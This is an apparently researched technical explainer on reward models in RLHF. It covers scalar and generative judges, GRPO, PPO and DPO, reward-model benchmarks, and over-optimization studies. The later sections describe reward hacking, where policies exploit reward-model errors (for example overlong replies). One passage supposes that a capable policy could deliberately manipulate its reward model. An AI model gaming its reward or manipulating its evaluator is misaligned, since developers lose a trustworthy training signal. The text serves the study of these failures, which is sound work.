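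When the two helpfulness scores in a comparison are equal, the ranking breaks the tie. If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 3, the first response moves up to 4.5 and the second down to 3.5. A ranking of 1 would move them to 6.5 and 1.5. A rollout's reward can therefore depend quite heavily on which two neighbors it is compared with, since the other 104 comparisons are skipped.

Even with this shortcut, scoring takes a lot of compute. Nvidia used 128 prompts per training step, which comes to 2,048 written judgments. The model that generates them uses 22 billion parameters for each token, about seven times as many as the policy. A scalar reward model would only process each of the 2,048 rollouts once, without generating any text.

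The base reward also made the rollouts much longer. Most of the extra length was in the policy's reasoning before its answer, which the reward model never saw. Nvidia does not count this as reward hacking and compares it to models that think longer to earn better rewards on math problems. But most of the prompts didn't need long reasoning, so Nvidia adjusted each rollout's reward based on its length relative to the others for the same prompt. The rollout with the shortest reasoning gained half a point relative to the one with the longest, and the rollout with the shortest answer gained the same amount relative to the one with the longest answer. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer could each earn another half point, but only if the rollout's base reward was at or above the 80th percentile for its prompt. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

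The policy's final reward thus combined predicted human judgments with Nvidia's preference for brevity. Length alone could change the reward by a full point, equal to one step on the helpfulness scale.

The reward model's accuracy on two public benchmarks and an internal test rose steadily as it trained. The finished Nemotron 3 Nano averaged 67.7 on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark mentioned earlier, compared with 57.8 for a Qwen3 model of similar size and 48.6 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. It did much better than Qwen3 on difficult prompts (72.1 to 49.6) but slightly worse on creative writing (63.2 to 66.0). The models were trained differently, so these scores don't measure how much the generative reward model contributed. They also reflect GPT-4.1's judgments rather than people's.

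### Scalar and generative models at different sizes

Nvidia chose a generative reward model partly because several earlier papers had found that this type generalizes better than Bradley-Terry models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models of both types and several sizes on seven benchmarks, and also introduced new generative models called RM-NLHF. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks.

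| Reward model | Type | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar models tested | Scalar | 68.7% (8B) | 71.8% (70B) |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 57.6% (7B) | 70.4% (32B) |
| RRM | Generative | 59.0% (7B) | 70.1% (32B) |
| RM-NLHF | Generative | 63.4% (7B) | 73.0% (32B) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, prompted only | AI judge | 52.1% (7B) | 66.7% (32B) |

The paper prints an average of 64.8% for the smaller RM-NLHF model, but the seven individual scores average 63.4%.

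Wang and colleagues conclude that generative reward models benefit more from size, while scalar ones do better at small sizes. The figures for small models support the claim about scalar models well. The claim about size is less certain, because the two scalar models come from different developers who used different data. Most of the larger generative models' gains may come from starting with a more capable language model. The language model in the last row, which had no reward training, improves by almost 15 points between the two sizes, more than any of the trained generative models. GPT-5, which was only prompted, scored 74.6%, higher than every trained reward model in the comparison.

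### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model that guesses which of two responses is better will be right half the time. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the verdict a poor signal for training a judge. Checking the final answer works well in mathematics, though, because a problem has so many possible wrong answers that a model rarely reaches the right one through faulty reasoning.

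In one example, a reward model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It rated both as factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the other contained historical errors. Training on the verdict alone would fully reward the model's judgment, including its false claim that both answers were accurate.

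To estimate how common this is, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' critiques with the reasons that HelpSteer3's annotators had written down. Among judgments with the correct verdict, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for the smaller RM-R1 model. These rates may be too high, because the annotators wrote only 10 to 50 words per comparison, and a critique that raises a different but valid point could count as flawed. However, when the researchers tested the method on 49 critiques that they had labeled for correctness, Gemini's comparisons gave the right result for 92%.

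RM-NLHF adds a bonus to the usual reward when the verdict is right and the critique matches the annotator's main points well enough. Human critiques are expensive, and most of the 164,000 training pairs had none. RM-NLHF therefore trained a small additional model to predict the bonus for the other pairs and kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed. Without the updates, its predictions grew steadily less accurate. The critique bonus raised the smaller reward model's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%, using the recalculated figure. It also lengthened each training step by 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one.

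The effect on a policy was bigger. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, one against RM-NLHF and the other against a reward model trained on verdicts alone. They turned the pairwise verdicts into scores with a double-elimination tournament instead of Nvidia's circle. The RM-NLHF copy won an average of 52% of comparisons and lost 39% across four AI judges. Its lead ranged from about five percentage points to 23, depending on the judge.

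### Rewarding the reasons as well

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, measured the same problem differently in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They had GPT-5 break HelpSteer3 annotators' explanations into separate points, such as "response A exceeds the character limit". Each model under test listed its five main reasons for a verdict, and another language model matched these one to one with the human points. A model's rationale consistency is the share of human points matched by its reasons.

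One prompt asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same response as the human annotator. The annotator's explanation contained four points. o3's explanation included three of them, among them that the losing response broke the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini's included none. o3-mini instead cited the winner's emoji and the heading that claimed its ads were under 100 characters, and did not check the length of the other response. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested gave only about 40% of the points in the human explanations.

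The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that AI safety researchers normally use for a model that behaves well in training to conceal different goals. These experiments show no evidence of concealment, and a model that has learned to rely on superficial signs of quality would produce the same results.

Training on verdicts alone made the problem worse. The researchers trained one generative reward model with a reward for the correct verdict, and another with that reward multiplied by a measure of how well its reasons matched the human ones. The second model therefore earned nothing for a correct verdict with no matching reasons. Both became about equally good at predicting the human choice during training, but their reasons diverged:

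| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

On creative writing, which neither model had trained on, rewarding reasons mostly prevented a decline and added little improvement. A third version, trained on reasons alone, learned to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

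The models that gave better reasons also gave better verdicts on new material. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge and reasoning, the larger of two models scored 82.0% when trained on both reasons and verdicts, compared with 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone. The researchers then used these two reward models to train policies. On Arena-Hard-V2's creative writing prompts, the policy trained with the combined reward scored 69.1, and the one trained with the verdict reward scored 62.0. On hard prompts they scored 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping confidence intervals.

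Both groups' results suggest that annotators' explanations are worth collecting, but they don't show that the reward model bases its verdicts on the reasons it writes. A language model can pick a winner first and then write a plausible justification, so training it to match human explanations might partly just improve the justifications. Verdicts on new questions also improved, which is evidence that the training did more than that.

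Training one generative reward model to judge several kinds of task is also difficult because improvements in one area can undo those in another. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, added training data for one area at a time. Math data raised a small model's accuracy at judging math from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. Adding code data and then safety data raised safety accuracy to 82.2% but lowered math accuracy to 92.6%. This can happen because a reward based only on the verdict doesn't identify which parts of its critique the model should change.

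Su and colleagues instead trained separate specialist judges for math, code and safety, and used all three to teach one general model. The general model writes a critique, and the specialist for that area indicates whether it would have been more or less likely than the general model to write each token. Across eight benchmarks and two starting models, this improved average accuracy by about 5% relative to ordinary training on mixed data. What counts as a better response is relatively clear in these three areas. Training a specialist in tone or style would first require people to agree on what good tone or style is.

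## How a policy is trained against a reward model

A reward model can be wrong, particularly about responses unlike those in its training data. Developers therefore usually train a policy to raise its score while penalizing it for moving away from the model it started as, which is normally a model already fine-tuned to answer requests.

### The objective and its exact solution

For each prompt, training tries to maximize:

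expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Developers calculate it by dividing the probability of each response the policy writes by that response's probability under the starting model, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results over many responses. For a response that has become four times as likely, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes the divergence, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the RLHF Book, that developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model to compute the starting model's probability for every response.

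Exactly one policy maximizes this objective:

new probability = starting probability × e^(r/β) ÷ Z

Here r is the response's score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. No other policy does better, because the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the probabilities in this formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

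Suppose the starting model has only two possible responses, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β at 1, the first keeps its weight of 0.9, because e⁰ is 1. The weight of the second becomes 0.1 × e², about 0.74. Dividing both by their sum, 1.64, gives the second a probability of about 0.45. Halving β makes the same reward count for more:

| Response | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
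|---|---|---|---|
| First, reward 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Second, reward 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

With β at 1, a policy that wrote only the second response would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 10, about 2.30. Its total of −0.30 is lower than the starting model's 0.20. The exact solution has a total of 0.49.

Adding 10 to both rewards would multiply both responses' weights and Z by the same factor, leaving the probabilities unchanged, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores doesn't matter here. The formula also implies that very rare responses tend to stay rare. With β at 0.5, a reward of 2 multiplies a response's weight by about 55. If everything else scores 0, a response that started at one in a million ends at about 55 in a million.

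### One update

Nobody can calculate the exact solution for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Training moves the policy toward that solution in small steps, using a sample of rollouts each time. Policy-gradient methods do this by raising and lowering the probabilities of sampled responses. A popular one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the refund request, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean, 1.0, from each score gives advantages of +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The update changes the policy's parameters in the direction that makes each reply more likely, in proportion to its advantage. It therefore raises the probability of the reply that scored 2.0 and lowers that of the two that scored 0.5. The reply that scored 1.0 contributes nothing to the update. Every token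 in a reply has the same advantage, so a needless apology in the best reply becomes more likely too. The standard version of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.61 here, which gives +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82.

Scores for different prompts have no common scale, as the previous section explained, but comparing replies to the same prompt avoids this problem. If the reward model gave every refund reply 10 extra points, the advantages would be the same. But if all four replies got the same score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from post-training, describes this as a common problem with rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. A scalar reward model seldom produces exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences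 in its scores into full-sized advantages, including differences that are only noise.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older method, and ChatGPT's developers used a variant of it. PPO gets its advantages from another language model, the value model, which learns during training to predict, at each token, how well the response will eventually score. If the prediction drops sharply when a reply gives the wrong refund, PPO can assign the blame to the tokens around that point instead of the whole reply. However, PPO has to run four large models (policy, reward model, frozen starting model and value model), and the value model's predictions can be wrong. GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) need no value model, but they have to sample several rollouts per prompt. RLOO compares each rollout's score with the average score of the others.

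### How close training gets

In practice, β is often far below 1. The PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2* used 0.05, and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mostly used 0.005. At 0.005, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by e²⁰⁰, so the exact solution would almost always produce the highest-scoring response.

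Training stops well short of the exact solution. Wang and colleagues altered a reward model to give more credit for headers, bold text and lists, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it for 400 steps at three values of β. For about the first 30 steps, extra formatting appeared at roughly the same speed whatever β was. Fitted curves levelled off at 3.9 extra formatting elements per response with β at 0.01, and at 7.4 with β at 0.0025. Cutting β to a quarter therefore less than doubled the extra formatting, when it should have roughly quadrupled it if the policy had been near the exact solution.

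The researchers suspect that something in the training procedure holds the policy back as if β were about 0.0065 higher than its setting. In a later test, a smaller upward correction to β fitted the results when they raised the reward for formatting, but they needed no correction when they lowered that reward, so the cause is still unclear. At least early in training, though, the learning rate and the number of steps matter more than β.

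### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without a policy gradient. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a request and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. In the example with two responses, the better one has a probability of 0.1, so the chance of getting it at least once is 34% in four attempts and 81% in 16. With 16 attempts, the developer has to pay for all of them on every request.

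Rejection sampling does that extra computation during training instead. The policy generates several responses to each training prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best ones as if people had written them. This is simpler than GRPO and needs no value model or advantages, but it uses less of the information in the scores. From the four refund replies above, rejection sampling would keep the one that scored 2.0 and discard the others, while GRPO would also make the two that scored 0.5 less likely.

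Both methods depend on the starting model writing a good response often enough for the reward model to select it. They need the reward model only to rank responses correctly, so it doesn't matter whether the best response scores 1 point or 0.01 points above the next. In reinforcement learning, the size of that gap can make a large difference.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution in reverse. If a policy is the best possible one for some reward, the formula above can be rearranged to recover that reward:

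r = β × log(policy probability ÷ starting probability) + β log Z

In the example with β at 1, the probability of the second response rose from 0.1 to 0.451, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 1.51. The probability of the first response fell from 0.9 to 0.549, which gives −0.49. The difference between the two logarithms is 2.0, which equals the gap between the original rewards. The last term, β log Z, cancels because it is the same for both responses to a prompt.

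The Bradley-Terry model needs only this gap. DPO therefore puts it into the loss from the previous section and adjusts the policy directly on the pairs that people compared:

loss = −log σ(β × [log ratio of the chosen response − log ratio of the rejected response])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only the policy and a frozen copy of it, and it generates no rollouts during training. But the policy learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, so it gets no feedback on the mistakes it currently makes. The developer also doesn't get a reward model to score responses to new prompts or choose the best of n responses.

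*RewardBench 2* compares DPO and PPO on Tülu 3 8B. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks, and DPO raised that to 60.3. The best of the PPO runs scored higher than DPO, but most runs with reasonably good reward models only matched it. The researchers tried 17 reward models and a range of settings and reported the best intermediate checkpoint, which favors PPO. These results make DPO a strong alternative for a team that already has suitable comparison data.

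### Rufus-Air: a complete run

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an RLHF run at Amazon in unusual detail. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with supervised fine-tuning and then six stages of reinforcement learning with other rewards. They left RLHF until last, partly to limit the policy's exposure to a reward it could exploit. By then, the model's answers had grown longer without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked them for harmful or incoherent content. The team chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the policy would get feedback on its own rollouts.

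They collected no new human labels. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open scalar model from the Skywork project described earlier. They considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts, and used the reward model to score the responses that came with them:

| Dataset | Usable examples | Mean score, chosen / rejected | Mean tokens, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
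| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 / 12.08 | 1,055 / 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 / 2.95 | 439 / 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 / −8.41 | 79 / 73 |

When Chang and colleagues trained a policy on HelpSteer3's prompts, the reward rose slowly and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. This happened even though HelpSteer3's tasks are varied and the reward model separates its chosen and rejected responses by the widest margin in this table. The researchers concluded that the reward model could not score responses to these prompts reliably. They ruled out prompts with complicated instructions or agent tasks for the same reason.

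They chose HH-RLHF, the set with the shortest responses. Their first attempt with it had noticeably damaged coding and instruction following, so they removed examples whose original responses were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, and used only the prompts from the rest. They report no training result for the Arena prompts and don't say why they didn't choose them.

In each iteration, the policy generated five rollouts for each of 768 prompts, and GRPO updated it using the scores. The released model comes from iteration 29. If every iteration used a full batch, the policy had trained on about 22,000 prompts by then, less than a third of the set. The run used eight machines with eight GPUs each, plus one for the reward model.

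A length penalty lowered the scores of overlong responses, but only if the original score was positive. This makes the arbitrary zero point matter again. If all the reward model's scores were 10 points lower, the penalty would no longer apply to many long responses. Even the chosen responses in HH-RLHF average below zero, although the policy's responses may well have scored higher.

The team tracked the training reward, the mean response length and, every five steps, the reward on held-out prompts from Arena-Hard v2. Both reward curves use the Skywork model's scores, so mistakes by that model would not show up in either. The Arena-Hard v2 results in the table below come from a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which compared the policy's answers with those of an old version of GPT-4. The other tests don't rely on such comparisons, since IFBench uses verifiable instructions and AIME consists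 of math problems with short answers.

| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The stage clearly improved open-ended answers, at least according to the judge, but had little effect on the other skills. Creative writing improved the most but is still weak. GLM-4.5-Air, which the base model's developer post-trained, wins 60.3% of the creative writing comparisons. Chang and colleagues note they have not tried a reward model tuned for style.

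### Benchmarks for reward models

Training runs are expensive, so developers usually check whether a reward model is suitable by first testing it on a benchmark, which measures how often the model prefers the better response.

*RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Five of its six categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", math, safety, and staying on topic. The sixth has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer over another.

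Rufus-Air's reward model averages 78.4 on this benchmark, among the best of the open models tested. But it scores 50.0 for precise instructions, compared with 94.0 for safety and 96.4 for staying on topic. This fits the Amazon team's experience that the model could not judge complicated instructions. The category scores were more informative than the average, at least for choosing prompts.

The researchers then tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They do for best-of-n, where 113 reward models each chose from 16 responses and the correlation between benchmark score and performance on seven other tests was 0.87.

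For PPO, the benchmark was mainly useful for identifying bad reward models. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as they suited the model being trained. Some high-scoring ones barely helped because they came from a different lineage than the policy. For example, a reward model built on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama worked poorly for training a Tülu policy, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different mixes of prompts. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a reward model from one's own model, instead of downloading the finished one.

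A policy and its reward model don't always need to share an origin. Rufus-Air's policy came from the GLM family, but it improved with a reward model built on Qwen. The PPO experiments covered only one 8-billion-parameter policy, so it is unclear how much a shared origin matters in other settings.

The earlier *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

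### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, while a policy gradient also depends on how far apart the scores are.

The four refund replies scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Another reward model might score them 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005. It ranks them in the same order, so it is just as accurate. But its advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, are +0.01, 0, −0.005 and −0.005, so each update pushes the policy a hundredth as hard.

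Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread across a policy's likely responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to this variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one if the inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than everything else.

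Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might separate curt replies from friendly ones very well, but a policy that already writes only friendly replies would learn little from it. In the same simplified setting, the researchers prove that the starting policy can determine which of two reward models works better for training.

The researchers tested the argument on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong existing reward model to stand in for true human preferences. They trained five other reward models on the existing model's choices, varying how much of the data came from the policy's own responses. They also made a version of the existing model that ranked responses the same way but gave them scores that were closer together. The table shows three of the five trained models.

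| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

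The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a reward model could even raise the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. This advantage didn't last with longer training, as the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and quality sometimes fell, which the next section covers.

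After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and at 0.94 with a combination of the two. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including a deliberate extreme case with perfect accuracy and low variance, so they don't imply that accuracy is generally harmful. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in the reward model's own score. But that model was inaccurate, so the policy's true reward did not rise correspondingly.

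GRPO should weaken the effect, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. If a reward model shrinks all the gaps between those scores by the same factor, the division restores the original advantages exactly. The main experiment used RLOO, which skips this step. But GRPO can't restore distinctions that the reward model fails to make, and it amplifies whatever noise is left.

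### Which mistakes matter

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Razin co-authored, argues that a benchmark should not count every wrong ranking equally. Mistakes about responses that the policy rarely writes have almost no effect, because training seldom samples those responses. Scoring a poor response too low is also usually harmless.

Some reward model errors help training. Suppose a policy writes a bad reply 60% of the time, a mediocre one 39% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, and the correct rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.205. In the simplest version of the theory, the push on each reply equals its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. That is 0.39 × 0.295, or about 0.115, for the mediocre reply and 0.01 × 0.795, or about 0.008, for the excellent one. Training with the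 correct rewards therefore pushes the mediocre reply up about 14 times as hard, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on such replies for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre reply 0, training would push up only the excellent one.

They used this theory to design accuracy metrics that weight each error by the harm it does. Across several model families, these metrics usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

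Two reward models with the same accuracy can also differ in why they get answers right. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two language models as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B against each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

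When RRM-32B chose the right response on HelpSteer3, its written reasons didn't match the reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues think the policy learned to exploit the superficial features behind those verdicts, which is plausible given the earlier evidence on correct verdicts with bad reasons. But Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, so the effect of origin that *RewardBench 2* found could explain part of the difference.

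Best-of-n is also an unreliable test of how a reward model will work in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model did about equally well at choosing the best of n responses, but with two of them the policy quickly got worse under PPO. Best-of-n only selects from what a fixed model writes, while PPO moves the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its benchmark for individual users' preferences correlates much more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks do. Its advantage may come from testing the same kind of preference that the policy must later satisfy.

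### Forecasting a change of reward model

In their forecasting study, Wang and colleagues propose a more direct test for a developer who already has a policy. The policy writes about 16 responses to each of a set of prompts, and the developer scores them with both the current reward model and its possible replacement. The developer then checks which features of a response go together with a higher score from the new model.

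Suppose four replies have 300, 200, 200 and 100 words, and switching reward models changes their scores by +0.6, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.4. The average change is zero, but the longest reply's score rises and the shortest reply's score falls. Multiplying each reply's difference from the average length by its change in score, then averaging the four results, gives a covariance of +25. Because the covariance is positive, we would expect the new reward model to make the policy's replies longer.

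The researchers tested the method on eight altered reward models and six starting policies, and committed to their forecasts before training. They excluded two of the altered models because responses grew uncontrollably long. For the other six, the forecast was consistent across starting policies in 20 cases, and in all 20 they correctly predicted whether formatting, closing summaries and lists of resources would become more or less common. The method also explained 82% of the variation in how much formatting and length changed. For three ordinary replacements of the reward model, including ones trained on more data, it explained 66%.

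Quality was harder to forecast. The researchers used two stronger reward models as a stand-in for true quality and measured how far the training reward overstated it. Over steps 20 to 30, their forecast ranked the six altered models by this gap almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking had largely reversed, so a developer who stopped the comparison after 30 steps could choose the wrong reward model for a longer run. The three ordinary replacements kept their order, but all of these tests used one small policy.

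## What happens when a reward model is optimized too far

A policy that trains long enough against a reward model usually reaches a point where its scores keep rising but its responses get worse. Training past this point is called over-optimization. Reward hacking is a broader term for raising the score by means that don't improve the response. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

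### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

A reward model scores some responses too high and others too low, even when they resemble those in its training data. Training a language model on these scores makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they are good or merely overrated.

Suppose a reward model's score is a reply's true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores 4 points above average will then typically be only 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points will be error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this regressional Goodhart. The policy still improves, though less than its scores suggest, so this kind of error can't explain why quality eventually falls.

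Response quality is likely to fall once the policy moves away from the responses the reward model learned from. Suppose annotators compared refund replies of 20 to 150 words and usually preferred the longer one because it explained the calculation. The reward model could learn that longer is better, which is a decent guide within that range. Training then makes longer replies more common, until the policy writes 600 words and repeats the calculation three times. No annotator compared replies like these, but the reward model still scores them highly. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and think it caused most of the decline they measured. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

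A capable enough policy might also manipulate its reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their results may not hold for stronger ones.

Optimizing against an imperfect reward model doesn't always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the error does no harm in best-of-n, which depends only on the ranking. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which quality could rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor the responses that optimization makes more common.

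### The "gold" reward model experiments

Finding the turning point with human judges would require new comparisons at many stages of training, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

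Two formulas fitted the results. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and the gold score starts at zero:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α represents the initial gain, and β determines how quickly the gain wears off. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results for n up to 60,000.

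For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks where d equals α/(2β), which here corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 responses. Choosing from 60,000 responses gives a gold score only slightly higher than choosing from four. Halving β would double both the peak score and its distance from the starting policy.

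Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all of them, but β shrank steadily as the number of parameters grew, so quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

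Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The proxy also overstated their quality by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, though it eventually reached a higher gold score. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimization under the two methods.

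The biggest limitation is that the gold model may be wrong. If the people who labelled its training data chose answers that only looked better, the gold model learned the same mistake, and a policy that exploits that mistake would seem to improve. The proxies and the gold model also have the same architecture, so they may share errors that people would notice.

### Later measurements

Over-optimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, over-optimization in these methods can begin before the policy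 has finished one pass through its training data.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat post-training as picking the best item from a large random collection using only comparisons between pairs. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, they prove that the achievable improvement grows roughly with:

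√(the smaller of K and log M)

Letting the policy move further from its starting point improves it at first. Eventually the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it, and further optimization risks exploiting errors in the reward model. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of the theory, doubling the improvement achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

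The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while M explained 57.1%. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The experiments are good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. They also only selected from or reweighted responses that the starting model had already written. In reinforcement learning, a policy can drift toward text that the starting model would almost never produce. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with reinforcement learning and with human preferences to future work.

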